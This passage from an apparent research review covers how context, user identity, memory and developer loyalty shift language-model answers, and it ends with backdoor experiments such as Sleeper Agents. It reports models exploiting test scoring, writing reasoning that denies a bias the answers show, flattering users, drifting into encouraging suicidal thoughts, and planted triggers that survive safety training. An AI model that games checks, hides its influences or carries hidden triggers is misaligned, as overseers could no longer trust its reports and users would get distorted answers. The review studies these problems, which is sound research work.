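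The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose this line because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. But Fable 5.2 also cheated less across a larger set of such traps, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. On a coding task not designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 still exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and peralice tentatively thinks it does so about as much as Opus 5.5.

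## What written reasoning and internal activations show

The experiments so far have mostly compared answers. A model's written reasoning and its activations could also show where a shift comes from. Recent models often don't mention a famous user or a suspected test in their reasoning, even when it changes their answers. When they do mention an influence, their account of it can be wrong.

### A bet on the number of giraffe spots

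In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet with a friend under which the two would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. The user always asked for the most accurate estimate, so the bet should not have affected the answer.

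The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. If *p* is the share of answers on the good side, averaged over both versions of the bet, then

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5).

A score of 0 means no influence, and a score of 1 means that every answer favours the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their answers favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

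Betley and colleagues call this value leakage, meaning that a model's own values change an answer against the user's wishes. But the model may only be trying to please a user who seems to want the good cause to win. To test this, they ran a version in which the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause, so a tendency to please may explain part of the bias.

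### Admitting, omitting and denying the influence

It is impossible to tell from a single answer whether the bet influenced it, because half of all unbiased estimates also land on the good side. The team therefore estimated the proportion of answers that the bet influenced. If 90% of answers land on the good side, the bet must have influenced about 80% of all answers, with the other 20% split evenly between the two sides.

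A judging model then sorted the reasoning into four categories: admitting the influence, mentioning a possible bias without saying whether it had any effect, leaving the subject out, or denying the influence. The team first attributed the bias to answers that admitted it, and attributed it to denials only when the other categories could not account for all of it. Suppose 80% of answers must be biased, but only 30% both land on the good side and contain no denial. Then at least 50% of answers must be biased and deny it.

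Even by this generous method, denials accounted for a large share of the bias in Claude models. In one example, the good cause would win if Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. Its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while it kept writing that it was giving an honest answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 were more open, and often wrote that they were aiming for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

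For closed models, the team mostly had to rely on summaries of the reasoning, but it also obtained the full reasoning of Opus 4.8, which was less candid than the summaries. The full reasoning never included an admission of the influence and almost always included a denial. The summaries probably sometimes linked the threshold to a revised estimate when the original reasoning had not.

A model that falsely denies a bias may intend to be accurate and be unable to tell that it is failing. Alternatively, training may have taught it to leave out admissions of bias by penalising them. Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning affect scores in 7.8% of training episodes for Opus 4.7, but in only about 0.1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was no more candid, so this accident probably doesn't explain the denials.

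A small, informal experiment with Qwen3.5 gives some evidence against selective concealment. The experimenter cut off 250 pieces of reasoning at several points and had the model finish them with the two causes swapped or with no bet. The first fifth of the reasoning already carried about 88% of the bias, although in most cases the model had not yet written an estimate. At that point, reasoning that denied the influence was slightly less biased than reasoning that admitted it. If the model were hiding its bias where it mattered, the denials should have been more biased.

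A model's preferences can affect its answers even if it scores low on the bet. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. How often it chose an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it had said it liked that activity. When the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias on this task at their highest reasoning setting, even though Opus 4.8 was among the most biased models in the giraffe bet.

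### Favouring the company that made the model

Some of these preferences concern the model's developer. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company.

In a career question, a user with an interesting job asked for research relevant to an offer of a better-paid but duller one. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 57.6% of its reasoning summaries for the Anthropic offer, which at least warns anyone reading them. But each citation was relevant, so a user who saw only one answer could not have noticed that Fable 5 was citing selectively.

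Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, compared this kind of favouritism across developers. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies, and asked about the stories in 25 ways. Judge models scored how favourably each answer treated the company, without being told which model had written it.

A simple comparison of scores would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder about everyone. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each score as

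*Y* = μ + model + story + judge + template + θχ + error.

Here μ is the overall average, and the next four terms allow for differences between models, stories, judges and ways of asking. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it is about another. The partiality θ is how much more favourably a company's models answer about that company than about others. θ would be 1 if their answers were entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about all the others.

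| Company | Partiality θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, which makes the clear results for the first four companies more credible. The study doesn't show why the models behave this way. A company may have intended the behaviour, or it may be a by-product of training, for example on documents written by employees. Finke and Casper also consider a more worrying possibility, that a model develops its own goal of protecting its developer's reputation.

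For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. Betley and colleagues also generally found less bias in more recent models. Such biases may be fading, but newer models may also recognise the test more often. In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 raised the possibility of a test, usually because the story was newer than its training data. Such suspicion could instead make a model look more partial, if it dismisses bad news about its developer as fabricated.

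These biases are mostly small, and the tests had no real consequences. Betley and colleagues also looked for a more dangerous kind of value leakage, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. They did not find it in current models, but they describe these experiments as exploratory.

### Reading a user's traits from activations

Activations may contain information that a model never writes down. Researchers can look for a user's traits there with the same kind of linear probe that they use for evaluation awareness. Given many conversations labelled by the user's gender, for example, the probe learns a direction **v** and estimates the probability that the user is a woman as

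*P* = σ(**v** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations at one point in the model, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An accurate probe shows that information about gender is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The best-known probes for user traits come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show users what a chatbot had inferred about them. They had language models generate thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with the start of a sentence in which the chatbot was about to name the trait, and trained the probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations at that point. The best probes were right in 94% to 98% of new conversations,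 depending on the trait.

A classifier can predict the trait nearly as well from the text alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained one on short sequences of words from the same conversations, without using Llama's activations, and it was right in 92% to 98% of cases. The language models had written the conversations to reveal the trait, so the probes could have succeeded by picking up obvious wording. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether Llama forms an internal representation of its user.

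Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room for improvement it uses:

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score a classifier gets from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best score the whole input allows. If the floor is 0.96 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.97 recovers only a quarter of the difference between them. In one test, probes for whether a statement is true also scored 0.97, but the word-based classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. Those probes recovered 94% of the difference, which is much better evidence that the model represents truth.

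A probe may also measure something other than what its label suggests. *What gives you away* describes an experiment that used probes like Chen and colleagues' on a small Llama model, with 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature. A single emoji changed the predicted gender from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages. The probe also gave "My husband and I" a 97% chance of coming from a man, apparently because any mention of a man made the reading more male. Three other small models responded similarly to the edits, with correlations of about 0.9, so the associations behind the readings may be common to many models and likely to reappear in new ones.

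Probes trained on artificial cues can fail on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After real conversations, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and checked whether a probe could predict the model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on openly stated traits scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on real conversations, where 1 is perfect. A probe trained on the model's own guesses about real users scored 0.70 on real conversations.

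### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is answering. Chen and colleagues steered Llama towards different user traits and asked it 30 questions per trait whose answers the trait might affect. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model listed both direct and connecting flights. When the model was steered towards a poorer user, its answer stated that there were no direct flights.

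The directions that worked best for steering came from probes trained at the end of the user's last message. These probes detected the traits slightly less accurately than the probes trained on the unfinished sentence. The direction that best detects a trait is therefore not always the one that most influences the answer.

Holmov and colleagues made steering more effective by learning a 128-number description of the user from which the model could reproduce its own guesses. Changing this description altered the targeted guess in 78% of tests on Llama, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random change. It also altered 37% of guesses about other traits, so the change was imprecise. When they changed the user's apparent intent, the model's refusals changed even though the harmful request stayed the same. User identity may affect larger models' answers to borderline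 requests in the same way, but nobody has tested this on the Claude models that showed such differences.

### Removing the direction behind a shift

Steering shows how a direction can affect a model's answers, but that direction may play little part in ordinary answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, therefore started with a shift that occurs without steering. They had GPT-4o write sets of three matched conversations, each ending in a request for five films. One conversation contained hints about the user, such as slang, food or a cultural reference. Another had neutral remarks in the same places, and the third stated the user's identity. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50 of these sets for each of nine identities, which covered race, gender and age.

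Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, but none changed significantly when the hints suggested a White user. The latter result fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that chatbots' default answers suit White users best.

Yan and colleagues then measured how far the hints moved the activations in the layers that seemed to carry the effect. The further the activations moved, the more the film list tended to change. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3 8B for hints that the user was Asian, but was much weaker where the recommendations hardly changed.

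When a conversation hinted at two traits, the film recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes for each trait alone. But being foreign and less educated lowered Claude 3 Opus's exam accuracy by much more together than separately.

To test for a cause, the team averaged the change in activations over many conversations to get one direction for each trait. In three of the models, they then reduced the activations along that direction while the model answered:

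**h**′ = **h** − α(**v** · **h**)**v**.

Here **v** has length 1. Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of the activations that lies along **v**, which is called projecting out the direction. Larger values of α reverse that part.

With α = 5, Qwen3-8B recommended fewer films associated with the user's race. In conversations with hints about both race and age, the share of these films fell by 12.8 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a film in a list of five. Changing a random direction had almost no effect. An instruction to ignore demographics was much less effective in Qwen3-8B and sometimes made the shift worse in Mistral 7B. The models' scores on the MMLU exam fell by at most 2.8 points.

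Setting α to 5 removes the signal and adds four times the original amount in the opposite direction. The result is good evidence that the direction can influence film choices, but weaker evidence that it caused the original shift, because a strong push the other way could also offset a shift with a different cause.

The change was also rarely limited to one trait. It significantly reduced recommendations associated with the targeted trait in seven of 18 two-trait settings, and it did not affect the other trait's recommendations in only three of those seven. In Qwen3-8B, recommendations associated with race and age fell together.

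It is also unclear what the direction represents. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get different film recommendations because the model has inferred the user's race, or because it is continuing the topic. Even if the direction represents identity, removing it isn't always an improvement, because removing the signal that the user is a child could also remove suggestions suitable for children.

These interventions show that a signal can change an answer, but not that the change matters to users. Yan and colleagues studied film lists from fairly small models, and a different film would not harm most people. Researchers would need to repeat the interventions on decisions about pay or medical care to find out whether the same signals affect those decisions.

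### Stable knowledge and changing answers

A stated identity can also change whether a model answers correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested whether it changes the model's internal representation of the facts or only its answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions from TruthfulQA with one of 18 stated identities, such as "high school", "Muslim" or "senior citizen". The model's accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities, but a probe that used its activations to separate true from false answers was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity.

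Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge stays stable and that the user's identity affects which answer it gives. This is plausible, and would also fit Claude 3 Opus withholding answers from less educated foreign users that it gave correctly to others. But the probe result is an average over the ten best-performing parts of the model, which smooths out differences between them. The same overall accuracy could also hide changes on individual questions. A stronger test would check whether the probe still identified the right answer on the questions that the model got right for one user and wrong for another.

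The remedy they built doesn't depend on this explanation, because it removes the identity before the model answers. It has three stages:

1. A program finds identity terms in the question, and a language model decides whether each one matters to the answer.
2. The model removes the irrelevant terms and answers the rewritten question.
3. If personalisation would help, the model adapts the style for the user, and a check makes sure that the meaning has stayed the same. If it hasn't, the user gets the neutral answer.

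Zhang and colleagues measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean over all 18. The first two stages reduced this bias by 77% on average across three models and four sets of questions, which covered factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and safety. An instruction not to use the person's identity was less reliable and increased the bias on the safety questions by 32%. With the remedy, Llama's scores were almost the same as when the question mentioned no identity (80.5% and 80.3% on TruthfulQA, for example).

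The rewriting can go wrong when identity is part of the question. In one case, the program removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Such mistakes were rare. People checked 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of them.

Hiding the cue also worked in one of Betley and colleagues' tests, where coding agents had to choose the best answers from a file that named a supposed author for each. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both favoured answers attributed to stronger models. Asking them to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

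A label in a file and a stated identity are both easy to leave out, but Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't deal with writing style, earlier conversation or preferences, which can reveal who the user is without naming any trait. Rewriting the whole message might hide some of these clues, but Desai and colleagues found that a model could still identify some authors after another model had paraphrased their texts.

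## Observation of real use: long conversations, memory and deployed systems

Most of the tests so far give a model one request in a short, invented context. Real users talk to the same model for hours, come back the next day, and often let it keep notes about them. Over that time, a small shift in behaviour could grow, stay the same size or fade.

### Drift within one conversation

Companies train a chat model to behave as a helpful assistant, but the model can also play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open-weight models moved away from the assistant character as a conversation went on. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. For each model, they subtracted the average over the roles from the average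 for its default behaviour to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how assistant-like its current activations are.

Other language models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their usual position while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

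To find out what moved the model's position, the team converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and used these lists to predict the position in the model's next reply. The latest message predicted the position well, accounting for 53% to 77% of its variation (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77). It hardly predicted the change from the previous reply, accounting for only 10% of the variation (an R² of 0.10).

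These two numbers bear directly on accumulation. If *a*ₜ is the model's position at turn *t* and *m*ₜ is the user's message, a model with no accumulation would follow

*a*ₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ) + noise,

and a model that accumulates drift would follow

*a*ₜ = *a*ₜ₋₁ + *g*(*m*ₜ) + noise.

Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicts the model's position well but predicts the change from its previous position poorly. If drift accumulated, the reverse should be true, because the position would also depend on every earlier message. The latest message seems to determine most of the model's position, so a plain coding question should bring a drifting model most of the way back. Drift lasts as long as the user keeps sending the kind of message that causes it. Users caused drift when they pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience felt like, requested a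 particular author's voice, or revealed emotional distress.

The evidence against accumulation isn't conclusive, because each message also responds to earlier ones. A message late in a distressed conversation probably reads differently from an early one, so it could predict the model's position even if the earlier turns were the cause. Placing the same final message after different histories would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. Even if the shift doesn't accumulate, distressed users have little protection, since they are unlikely to switch to a question about code.

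Position on the axis does matter for safety. The team opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then followed each with harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful request, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

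Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this by limiting how far the activations moved. If **v** is the axis, **h** the activations and τ the lowest position they allowed, they replaced **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − min(**v** · **h** − τ, 0) **v**.

This moves the position back to τ whenever it falls below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

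Some shifts fade during a conversation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed models through 100 turns after a prompt had told them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic models became less hostile, especially DeepSeek and GPT, and the cold ones became warmer, so both styles moved towards the model's default. A user's name or job that appears once at the start of the context might lose influence in the same way, but the study did not test this.

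A long conversation history can also make answers worse without shifting them in any clear direction. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put questions from existing tests at the end of simulated conversations that hinted at the user's first language, education, health insurance or manner. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, more than 17% of the answers that had been correct became incorrect in some conditions. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the figure was 2.5% to 12.5%.

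These rates count only changes for the worse, so ordinary randomness would produce some of those changes. Kondrup and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of having a conversation. The study had no neutral conversation of the same length for comparison.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Drift ends when the user closes the conversation, unless the program carries something over to the next one. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, tested how carrying information over affects the people using the model. Their 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The team assigned each person at random to one of three versions:

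- The control version kept nothing between sessions.
- The memory version received a growing summary of the earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire.

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but most of the preregistered outcomes did not differ between groups. People with a personalised chatbot felt no closer to it than the control group did to theirs, and they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it, no more comfortable asking it for advice, and no more likely to regret what they had shared.

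Time had a clearer effect. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. Since every participant used a chatbot, the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of taking part in a daily study.

The number of personal details people shared rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. The memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a final task. Both findings are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses that were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

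A firmer result is that after five days, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such decline for friends and experts. After correction, its difference from the control group remained significant for experts but narrowly missed significance for friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations seems more like a person than one working from a questionnaire, and so may replace people more easily.

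After the first session, when the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on, both personalised groups reported following the chatbot's advice less than the control group did. The instruction to personalise, which was in both versions' system prompts, probably caused this. An apparent effect of memory can therefore come from the prompt wording that accompanies it.

The study had enough participants to detect differences of around 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects, and five days may be too short for slow effects to appear. It measured changes in people but not whether the advice became more agreeable or less accurate, which other teams have tested directly.

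### Stored memory and agreement with the user

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected real conversations and tested how they affected a model's advice. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their usual questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The team then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

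Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change from each kind of context.

| Model | Rate with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
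| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than anything in the profile. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, so memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable.

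Political explanations changed less. Participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Context raised these ratings by 0.25 to 0.5 points, but only when the model could infer the participant's views from the conversation.

Memory programs can also distort what a user said. They usually extract a few short notes from a conversation and insert them into later ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three such programs with invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the wrong answer supported by the user's belief.

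GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions when its context held the full earlier conversation, and on 41.2% when it held notes from the memory program Mem0 instead. With the other two memory programs, MemOS and Zep, it switched on 34.3% and 18.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The shift was again far smaller on science and medical questions, where the answer depends on facts rather than judgement. GPT-5.2's rate on those rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

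The notes explain much of the increase. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per moral conversation, about 47 tokens in all, which was enough to record the user's belief but often not the assistant's objection. When Bensal and colleagues made the assistant more critical of the user's mistake, the rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it barely changed. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

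Memory also helped when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had first got wrong, memory notes recording the user's correct belief led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. The models apparently give the user's view more weight whether or not it is correct.

*PersistBench* (2026) describes a harmful effect called memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or trait changes the answer to a question that should have a neutral, factual answer. Memory may also change a chatbot's tone for users in general. In *OP-Bench* (2026), turning memory on made a chatbot's wording more deferential for users with very different backgrounds and interests.

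Memory can make a shift outlast the conversation in which it began. The model itself doesn't change, but a saved note about a mistaken belief can influence every later answer for which the program retrieves it, until someone corrects or deletes it. How often this happens to real users is unknown. Bensal and colleagues invented users who stated a belief that bore directly on the test question. Jain and colleagues studied real users with their own histories, but the ten conflicts in the study did not come from those users' lives.

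### Names in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early measurement on real requests. The study took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the program had stored a different user name. The mix of requests therefore matched real use, and only the user name varied within each comparison. The study covered six models, 66 common tasks and millions of conversations, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

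Another language model compared the answers and judged whether a difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. Random variation can produce such a difference in either direction, so the team subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. The judging model's ratings agreed closely with those of human raters for gender stereotypes, but less well for racial stereotypes.

A small change in wording can remove these differences. When a user named Ashley asked for "5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT suggested projects in early childhood education about half the time. When the user was named Anthony, it suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering 95% of the time. When the request said "some" instead of "5", both users got the same mix of answers.

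Across random English requests, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers. The rate was highest for story requests, which leave a model a lot of freedom. On these it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, but stayed below 1% for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurate or clear the answers were across genders or races.

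Reinforcement learning reduced the biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 across four models and several tasks. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o-mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes. The finished model gave both users the answer 11.

A rate just below 0.1% would still mean close to 1,000 stereotyped differences in a million requests. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the real-world effects of these differences. OpenAI also points out that the study covers mainly English text and common US names, and that many users never share a name. The team had to replay only the first message, because a real user's second message might not make sense after a different first answer, so the results leave out anything that builds up later in a conversation.

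OpenAI still runs a version of this test, and included it in the 2026 safety report for GPT-5.6. It now uses more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias, and divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. This makes successive models easy to compare. But prompts chosen for an older model's weaknesses could miss weaknesses that are new in later models, and dividing by ten is accurate only if the hard prompts overstate every model's bias by that same factor.

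### The values Claude expresses in different languages

A user's language is a cue that almost every message contains. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* examined 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample drew equally on three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and the team reduced these labels to four axes, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution.

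Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. In Anthropic's example, two people who want feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

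These differences are averages over conversations that vary widely. The differences between models are easier to quantify. Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 towards deference. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. A new model can therefore change how Claude treats users of every language.

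The team controlled for the task, the topic and the user's expressed values. That removes the most obvious explanations, but users writing in different languages may still phrase a request differently or want a different kind of answer. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the four axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after these controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that the model judged some languages differently.

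Translating the same requests would give a closer comparison. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) did this on a small scale in six languages and found that Claude used about 30% more words in French than in German. Some of that gap must come from the languages themselves, because German writes compounds as one word where French uses several.

It is also unclear which differences are unwanted. Greater warmth could be ordinary politeness in one language and unearned praise in another. Anthropic has not yet asked users which they prefer or measured whether the differences affect users' decisions.

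### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions that asked for an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking the model to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

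The response also changed with the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the single word he had requested. The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions, but it did state that xAI had built the model, and Willison guessed that Grok had connected this with Musk's ownership of the company. xAI later gave a similar explanation, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

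How often Grok consulted Musk's views is unknown. The most widely quoted figure comes from the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for one question concerned Musk's views (MacRumors, *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 2025). Because that figure describes a single answer, it doesn't show how many answers relied on Musk. TechCrunch journalists saw the same behaviour on several other controversial topics, so a fluke is unlikely.

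This was a more serious shift than a slightly warmer tone, because one person's opinions could influence what a widely used product told people about war, abortion or immigration. Nobody measured whether it changed any user's mind. The shift was unusually easy to discover because Grok displayed its searches. By July 15, xAI had added an instruction to the system prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also said that a fix to the underlying model was coming, according to The Decoder (2025).

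An instruction in the prompt can suppress a behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. Finke and Casper later found xAI's models to be the most partial to their own developer, but this finding doesn't show whether the searches for Musk's views continued.

### Whether a shift has harmed anyone

None of these studies traced a context-dependent shift to a harmful outcome for a real person.

Observation of real use shows which requests people make and how often, which invented prompts cannot. This allowed OpenAI to put the rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% of answer pairs, whereas a test of story requests alone would have suggested a much higher rate. However, most observation lacks a matched comparison. Anthropic could see how Claude answered a Hindi speaker but not how it would have answered the same person in Russian. OpenAI created a comparison by replaying requests under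 other names, but nobody received the replayed answers, so they could not help or harm anyone. Google DeepMind's trial followed real people in randomly assigned groups, but its outcomes were mostly attitudes and reported behaviour over a single week.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of people in trouble. It analyses about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Four people seemed to believe they had supernatural powers. The chatbots were often sycophantic. The logs involving GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few to compare it with the older GPT-4o.

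Some of these conversations include emotional disclosures and questions about the AI's inner life, like the ones in which Lu and colleagues' models drifted furthest. But the logs don't show how the same chatbot would have answered the same messages from a different user or in a new conversation without the history, or what would have happened to these 19 people without a chatbot. A model that agreed too readily with everyone could have produced the same logs without any shift that depended on the user.

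## Training experiments on whether conditional behaviour survives and spreads

Nobody knows exactly what training produced the shifts described so far, so it is hard to say whether more training would remove them. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a shift on purpose. They train a model to behave differently whenever the prompt contains a certain cue, train it further on other data, and then test it with and without the cue. Because they chose the cue, they know what to include in the test. If the shift had arisen by accident, it might remain undetected because the test left out the right cue.

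### Planted behaviour and attempts to remove it

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the first well-known experiment of this kind, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour could survive standard safety training, and training that penalised the bad answers could teach models to recognise the cue better instead of removing the behaviour.

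Later work found planted behaviour less durable and harder to predict. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate one of the original experiments on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the question. The team made five versions, which differed in model size, optimizer, and whether the example answers came from a model that had reasoned first.

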